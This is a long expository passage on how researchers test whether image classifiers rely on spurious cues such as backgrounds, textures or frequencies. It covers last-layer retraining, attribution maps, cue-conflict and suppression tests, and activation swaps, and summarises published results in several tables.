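### Retraining the last layer

Many networks that fail on conflict images still contain the information they need. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then replaced its last layer, which turns the final activations into class scores, and kept all the other weights fixed. They trained the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of each bird-background combination. To make the result more stable, they did this ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

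Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as we would expect if the new layer relied less on a background that usually matched the label. When the researchers retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, so there were too few of these images to train a network to classify birds without earlier training.

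A new last layer of this kind is a linear probe for the label. Its success shows that the activations already contained the information in a form the old last layer could have used.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. The worst group in the last column is the bird class with the lower accuracy.

| Match rate in training | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
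|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The three networks recognised birds about equally well in pictures without scenery. A network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the example with cows and camels.

In the reversed task, the networks had to identify the background, and the bird was the misleading cue. At a match rate of 100%, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on pictures with birds and 92.7% on the backgrounds alone. The networks could therefore rely too much on either the bird or the background.

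In a test without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues grouped handwritten digits into five classes, such as "0 or 1" and "2 or 3", and gave each class its own colour.

| Match rate in training | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

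A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. The original scores fell steeply as the match rate rose, but the scores after retraining barely changed up to a match rate of 95%. Most of the drop from 85.1% to 40.8% came from how the second network's last layer weighted the information about digits, though a tester who saw only the drop might have concluded that the network represented far less of that information.

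Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to investigate why group DRO does so much better than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% in the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. Retraining the last layer of each network changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. Almost all of group DRO's advantage had therefore come from a better last layer rather than from better information about the birds. The results were similar on their other image and text datasets.

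Sometimes the main problem is in the layers before the last. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different classes, it chose by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves a model susceptible to spurious correlations.

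### Where the information came from

The retraining results seem to contradict those of Hermann and Lampinen, but the experiments differ in several ways, including pretraining. The Trifeature networks started from random weights, while the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of birds. The next table separates the two stages of training. The CelebA task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the misleading cue.

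| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the dataset did nearly as well as one that had. Izmailov and colleagues got a similar figure, 88.2%, and reached 94.0% with a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of what a network learns in training. Much of the information about birds was already in the network before it trained on the correlated pictures, and survived that training.

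Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is little better than guessing between two classes. This suggests that the network largely failed to learn the object. The shortcut may not be the cause, because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn much about birds from scratch. Retraining worked well without ImageNet on CelebA, which is much larger.

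The match rate also matters. Hermann and Lampinen found that a cue could fade even when both cues always matched the label. Kirichenko and colleagues studied this case with pictures made of two halves, like the digits and vehicles of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. At a match rate of 100%, networks scored zero in the worst group for all three kinds of picture.

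The researchers then retrained the last layers of the networks that had trained on both halves. For comparison, they also retrained the last layer of a network that had trained only on the top halves. That network's earlier training had included no clothing or vehicles, but it scored 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the vehicles. The networks that had trained on both halves scored about the same. So a score of around 92% for clothing does not show that they had learned anything about clothing, because features learned from the 0s and 1s were enough to reach it.

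With digits in the bottom half, retraining gave 99% for the network trained on both halves and 92.5% for the one trained on only the top, so training on both had helped. At match rates of 95% and 99%, it helped for all three kinds of picture. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks usually learn the core cue unless the correlation is perfect and the core cue is much more complex than the shortcut. The experiment with binary digits is an exception, because the hard cue became difficult to recover even though the easy cue was imperfect. But the hard cue was imperfect too, whereas the core cue in the two-part pictures always matched the label.

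Finally, the two groups of researchers judged their results by different standards. Hermann and Lampinen asked whether a cue was easier or harder to recover than from an untrained network, while Kirichenko and colleagues mainly asked whether a new last layer could classify well. Training can make a cue harder to recover but still leave it recoverable enough for a new last layer to classify accurately.

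A tester can apply both standards to the 3D Shapes example, in which a network got 70% of the conflict images right. The tester would train a new last layer on fresh scenes with all four wall hues equally common, then do the same for an untrained network. Suppose the new layers score 98% on conflict images for the trained network and 60% for the untrained one. The trained network must then have learned a good deal about shape that its original last layer did not fully use. If both scored 75%, there would be little sign that the trained network had learned shape at all.

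### When activations contain the background

Finding the background in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Izmailov and colleagues trained a probe to tell land from water using the activations of a network trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 91.4% in its worst group. Yet a last layer can also classify birds well on either background using activations from the same kind of network, because it can give little weight to information that a probe finds easily.

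Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, compared the two kinds of evidence across many networks, using points on a plane instead of images. The points form a windmill, and each has two binary properties, one that determines its blade and one that determines its distance from the centre. The blades are twisted, so distance is much easier to read than blade. In 39,600 of the 40,000 training points, the two properties were always equal. In the other 400, a coin flip decided the distance, so the properties matched in 99.5% of all training points.

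A small network learned a separate set of activations for each property and predicted the property from them. It identified the blade correctly for 99.97% of new points when the properties were equal, but only 58.56% when they were independent. Independent properties still match on half of the points. If the network got nearly all of those right, it got only about 17% of the others right, so its blade predictions mostly followed the distance.

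The researchers then measured how strongly the two sets of activations depended on each other when the properties were independent. Their measure is high if points with similar activations in one set tend to have similar activations in the other. It is 0 for independent sets and was 0.79 for this network. When they gave the 400 independent points as much weight in training as all the other points combined, the measure fell to 0.54 and accuracy on independent points rose to 68.65%.

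They repeated this with networks of one to six hidden layers, varying the width and length of training. Dependence and relative loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81. Every network with a large loss had strongly dependent activations, so in this task weak dependence would have been a reason to expect a small loss. Strong dependence would not have been enough to predict a large loss, because some networks with strongly dependent activations lost little or no accuracy.

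Reducing the dependence seemed to help. When independent points made up 5% of the training data, a penalty on dependence raised accuracy on such points from 71.0% to 86.4%. The method also rewards activations for matching their own property, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. A correlation found with one artificial dataset also does not show how often image classifiers carry background information without using it.

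### Strong activations and important ones

Some methods identify the properties that account for most of the variation in a layer, on the assumption that these matter most to the network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests this assumption by training networks to report several properties through separate outputs. The properties were unrelated, so none could serve as a shortcut for another, and each mattered equally to the task.

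In one experiment, a small network received 32 binary digits. It had to report the value of one digit, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is harder. It learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, but the single digit's value accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the researchers plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variation, the points formed two clusters that depended only on that digit. Someone who saw only that plot might have concluded that the network had not learned whether the sum was odd.

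The order of learning explained part of the difference. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

With images of coloured and textured shapes, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour fastest. The property that ResNets represented most strongly changed when the images contained three objects and the task had fewer possible answers. Strength of representation is therefore a poor guide to which property a network learned first or how well it learned that property.

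A linear probe is less vulnerable to this problem because it can pick out a weak pattern if it has enough training images, as the network's own output layer had done for the hard property. But a probe trained on few images, or with a strong penalty on large weights, could miss the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on these activations to predict a label that the easy and hard properties indicated equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. This may help explain why Park and colleagues' probes learned to use textures so readily from frozen networks.

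A researcher can test whether a pattern of activations affects the output by changing the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference in activations with and without a property, then added or subtracted that difference. This reversed the network's answers about that property and, unless the change was very large, did not affect its answers about the other property. An ordinary probe can't provide this evidence because it doesn't alter what the network does.

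### Attribution maps and the spurious score

An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's answer. If the highest scores for a picture of a cow fall on the grass, the map suggests that the network used the background. Unlike a reversal test, this method needs no special images, so it might reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on networks whose shortcuts they already knew. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To the training images of one class, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then measured each network's reliance with a spurious score:

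spurious score = share of images that the network assigns to the linked class after the signal is added, among those it did not assign to that class before

A network counted as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The spurious score is close to the following rate but excludes errors that the network would make anyway. Suppose a network labels 60 of 100 cows on sand as camels, and would label 20 of those 60 cows as camels even on a plain grey background. The following rate is 60%. The sand changed the answer for 40 of the other 80 cows, so the spurious score is 50%.

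Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of making attribution maps. The maps usually highlighted the signal when it was visible and the tester knew what to look for, but they often highlighted it for normal networks too. The table shows how closely the maps for dog pictures with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attribution method | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
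|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The two columns are so similar that a map centred on the tag would hardly help a user decide whether the network relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably indicated the blurred-background shortcut, even when the researchers were looking for it.

Users who do not suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and shortcut-reliant networks on such pictures. For the hand X-rays, three of the methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers count as weak. But a user normally has only one network to inspect, and a different-looking map would not show that a tag was the reason.

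They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew what to look for and had a different kind of explanation, which measures how sensitive the network is to a concept the user specifies.

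OSCAR, a method published by Achara and colleagues in 2025, tries to make the maps more informative by comparing three networks: the network under test, one trained on balanced data to predict the same label, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut. The method divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution scores in each network. It then removes the part of the ranking that the balanced network explains, and checks whether what remains for the network under test resembles what remains for the shortcut network. This should reduce false alarms, because a tag that attracts high scores even in a normal network should also attract them in the balanced one.

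Their 2026 study applies the comparison to each image separately and groups images with similar patterns. On most datasets, the 20% of test images that this method ranked as riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. The evidence that the method finds the right regions is mixed. Covering the regions linked to the label usually lowered accuracy more than covering random regions, but covering those linked to the shortcut had inconsistent effects. On Waterbirds, covering the shortcut regions left overall accuracy about the same and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The researchers point out that covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training images.

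OSCAR is better at avoiding false alarms than at finding unsuspected shortcuts, because the user has to name the shortcut and label images for it before training the comparison networks. The method Fel and colleagues used on chest X-rays does not require the user to name a shortcut, but it starts from features that separate the classes in the training images, which shows only that a classifier could use them.

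## Tests that remove one cue at a time

A suppression test removes a suspected cue from the image and measures how much accuracy the network loses. The reversal test uses conflict images, which show which of two cues the network follows when they indicate different classes, but not how much it depends on either cue in ordinary images, where the two usually agree.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a convolutional neural network (CNN) may follow a cue in a conflict test because the cue is prominent, yet depend more on another cue in ordinary pictures.

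The network in the earlier example gives 2 points for the animal and 3 for the ground, so the ground determines the label whenever the two disagree. Suppose the ground is visible and matches the animal in 60% of the ordinary photographs, and the other 40% are close-ups that show no ground.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100% |
| Photographs with the wrong ground | 0% |
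| Ordinary photographs with the ground removed | 100% |
| Ordinary photographs with the animal removed | 80% |

Without the animal, the network correctly classifies the 60% of photographs that show the ground and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. Removing the animal lowers accuracy by 20 points and removing the ground doesn't lower it, so the suppression test ranks the animal above the ground. The conflict test gives the opposite ranking, because the network always follows the ground when the two cues conflict.

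Both results are correct. The first matters to someone who plans to use the network on beaches, and the second to someone who plans to use it on close-ups. If removing the ground causes no loss, the animal is enough when the ground is missing, but the network may still use the ground when it is present.

### Texture against shape

The best-documented disagreement between the two kinds of test is about texture and shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by showing people and four convolutional networks black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than the people, but they had never seen such images in training, so their low scores might have come from the unfamiliar style rather than a need for texture.

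They therefore used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make more natural-looking images that contained both cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 combinations from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly.

| | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
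|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The network's design does not force this preference. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, 81% of its answers matched the shape.

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, so they are not following rates. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of convolutional networks on the same images. When the networks were limited to the 16 categories, 20% of their answers matched the shape and 30% matched the texture. The texture share was therefore 60%, but the texture-following rate was only 30%, because about half of the answers matched neither cue. When the networks could choose any ImageNet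 class, 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture.

A network's shape share can also rise when the network has not improved. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on images altered slightly to fool it. On the images with conflicting cues, the shape share was 22% for the ordinary network and 74% for the other. They then tested both networks on pictures that contained only outlines and scored them by how high they ranked the correct class, with 1 as the best possible score. The ordinary network scored 0.56 and the other scored 0.43.

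### Three faults in the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues criticise three features of the original experiment.

The texture pictures contained more than texture. A "bottle texture", for example, showed many bottles side by side, with their shapes and colours, so a network that chose "bottle" might have recognised those small shapes.

Style transfer also spread the texture across the whole image, including the background, so the texture covered far more of the image than the outline did. There is good evidence that this affected the measured preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* describes an experiment that replaced the background of these images with white and then gradually restored it. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture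 preference in a control experiment that kept the texture inside the object's outline.

The last criticism concerns the human participants, who answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. This may have encouraged them to choose by shape. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but they still often chose the shape. People may find shape hard to ignore, or these ten may not have been able to recognise the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, they named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures.

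People's preference for shape and networks' preference for texture are therefore both partly a result of how the images were made. The faults do not show that either preference is absent in ordinary pictures. Burgert and colleagues used suppression to test whether they are.

### What networks lose without each cue

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and changed them in four ways:

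- to disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares;
- to disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid;
- to reduce texture, they smoothed out fine detail with a filter that keeps strong edges;
- to remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the changed pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

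| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the standard network's performance far more than any other change. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Newer training methods greatly reduced the reliance on local shape without changing the architecture.

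The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the standard ResNet-50 did lose slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape. The main question is whether parts such as an eye or a wheel count as shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues count them as shape, but many also appear in the texture pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used.

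Most of the 800 photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they probably contained several strong cues. In a broader test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture mattered more in this test than in the 800 photographs, perhaps partly because the classes are more alike. Even so, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more than removing texture did in 88% of the classes.

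The order also depends on the kind of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on several sets of medical images depended more on colour. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at a time on ordinary photographs, which leaves less opportunity for one cue to make up for the loss of another. The networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

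### Whether the removals are comparable

Suppressing a cue can make an image unfamiliar to the network, which is the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use cue conflicts. A picture cut into 36 shuffled squares looks like nothing in the training set, and a network might fail on it for that reason alone. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the edges between the squares may themselves affect a network. They also note that some newer training methods cut out parts of images. This could make a network more tolerant of shuffled squares without changing how it uses shape in intact pictures.

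No transformation removes exactly one cue. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing with typical settings left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. The comparison is therefore between removing about half of the texture and removing most of the shape. The texture measure also covers only fine detail. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling breaks up any coarser pattern, such as the patches on a giraffe, but the measure would hardly change.

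In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, proposed a common scale for such changes. They describe each picture with a fixed set of measurements that does not come from a neural network, and find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unchanged pictures. They then calculate

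damage = 1 − (separation after the change / separation before the change)

where separation is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A value of zero means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as before.

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and smoothly bent them to disrupt shape, then compared changes that damaged the images by about the same measured amount. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier result.

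Jiang and colleagues also changed both transformations, so the common scale may not explain the reversed result. Even in a pilot comparison that did not match the damage, four of the five networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending. A ResNet-50 kept 64% after blurring and 72% after bending. Blurring softens edges, which the earlier filter was designed to keep, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. Bending, unlike shuffling, keeps neighbouring parts of an object together. Applying the new scale to the original filter and shuffling would show how much difference the scale makes.

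The scale may also be biased, because its measurements record where each pattern lies in the picture. Moving the parts of an object may therefore reduce the measured separation more than it harms recognition. The scale would then rate a mild bend and a severe blur as equally damaging.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the suppression method detected greater reliance on shape in networks trained with that aim. It did not, even for three networks trained on images with altered textures. This counts against the method only if the training worked as intended, and three networks is a small sample.

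The dispute remains open, and it matters for backgrounds too. Turning the background grey may be a mild change and blurring the object a severe one, so the resulting losses in accuracy do not show which cue a network needs more. This limits what we can conclude from the suppressed views of Park and colleagues, who blurred the object and removed the texture. It is safer to remove only the background and compare two networks, one trained with the correlation and a control trained without it. If the first loses much more accuracy, the editing is unlikely to be the only reason.

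### When the cue survives in the new test set

A tester can collect new images in a different style instead of editing existing ones, but this removes a cue only if the new images lack it. Some cues are hard to see. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency), and a network can learn to recognise a class from a few of them.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and ranked the frequencies by how much each removal increased the network's error. They then reduced every test image to the top 5% of frequencies for that class. If the network still recognises the class but also assigns many images from other classes to it, those frequencies act as a shortcut.

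When images were filtered to keep only the frequencies associated with zebras, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% before filtering. The pattern was the same for container ships. In a separate example, a network classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with more than 99% confidence.

Wang and colleagues then built a new test set of drawings, sculptures, toys and other unusual images from ten classes related to those in training. An answer was correct if it named the related training class, such as "zebra" for a horse or "container ship" for a fishing vessel. The ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 92% to 37%. It got 43% of the fishing vessels right, which have textures similar to those of container ships, but only 3% of the horses, which lack a zebra's stripes. The researchers argue that the surviving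 shortcut made the network seem to generalise better than it did.

The results for fishing vessels only partly support this. Five of the six networks did better on them than on the average class. But the network with the highest score, 64%, was trained on repainted images, and the filtering test had found almost no container-ship shortcut in it. Most networks also scored well above average on fire trucks, for which Wang and colleagues had identified no shortcut. The low score for horses is hard to interpret too, since a network that does not label a horse as a zebra is not obviously making a mistake.

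A test that removes one cue can leave others in place. Suppose a tester replaces photographs of cows with paintings to see whether a network can classify cows without its usual cues. If most of the paintings also show cows on grass, a high score is weak evidence that the network recognises the animal.

### Removing a cue inside the network

The subtitle of *Inference Dynamics* says that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. This sounds like a serious problem for suppression tests, but the removal it refers to takes place inside the network. Wang and Lu ran the network on an original image and on a matched copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location in the original and replaced them with the activations from the copy. They then let the network finish and calculated

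share of the effect undone = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score for the copy)

If the original answer scores 10, the copy scores 6, and the score after the swap is 7, the swap has undone three quarters of the cue's effect.

In early layers, the swap undid most of the effect. In 86% to 93% of the image pairs, depending on the dataset and network, it stopped working at a later layer, typically about 60% of the way through the network, and did not work in the layers after that. In 80% to 89% of the pairs, the difference between the two images had started to spread beyond the cue's location before the swap stopped working.

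The networks' architecture partly explains this. A unit in a late layer of a convolutional network responds to a large part of the image, so units at the bird's location also respond to the water around it. A vision transformer can collect information from the whole image in a separate global token, which the swap doesn't change. So even if a late swap has no effect, the network may still have used the cue. Removing the cue from the image avoids this problem because no layer receives it.

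Wang and Lu also report what happened when they removed the cue from the image, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| | Waterbirds, aligned images | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, aligned images | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 98.1% | 75.8% | 98.3% | 47.7% |
| Cue removed from the image | 93.0% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 63.8% |
| Cue reset inside the network | 97.2% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 77.3% |

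On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, accuracy on the original images was 22 points lower in the worst group than on aligned images. Removing the background from aligned images lowered accuracy by only 5 points. As with the cows and camels, a wrong background lowered accuracy much more than a missing one. The editing itself may account for some of the 5-point drop.

The method in the last row reconstructs the activations at the cue's location as if the cue were absent. For each image, it chooses a layer before the point where swaps stop working. It did better than removing the cue from the image, but the user has to mark where the cue is.

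### Five tests compared

Removing the ground can distinguish the network in the opening example from one that uses only the ground, whereas conflict and randomisation tests cannot if the ground is always visible.

The table compares five tests for a classifier with two equally common classes. Insertion means adding a background to images that lacked it and counting how many predictions change to the class correlated with that background, as the spurious score does. The conclusions hold only if the editing doesn't damage the images in other ways and no other cue changes along with the background.

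| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict: the object appears on the other class's background | Accuracy far below 50% | The network uses only the object |
| | Accuracy stays high | The background overrides the object in most of these images |
| Randomisation: the background has no relation to the class | Accuracy falls to about 50% | The network recognises these objects on any background |
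| | Accuracy stays high | The network uses only the background |
| Removal of the background | Accuracy falls to about 50% | The object alone is enough for the network |
| | Accuracy stays high | The network needs the background in these images |
| Removal of the object | Accuracy falls to about 50% | The background alone is enough for the network |
| | Accuracy stays high | The network needs the object in these images |
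| Insertion of the background | Many answers change to its class | The background has no effect on the answers |
| | Few answers change | The background can overturn most of these answers |
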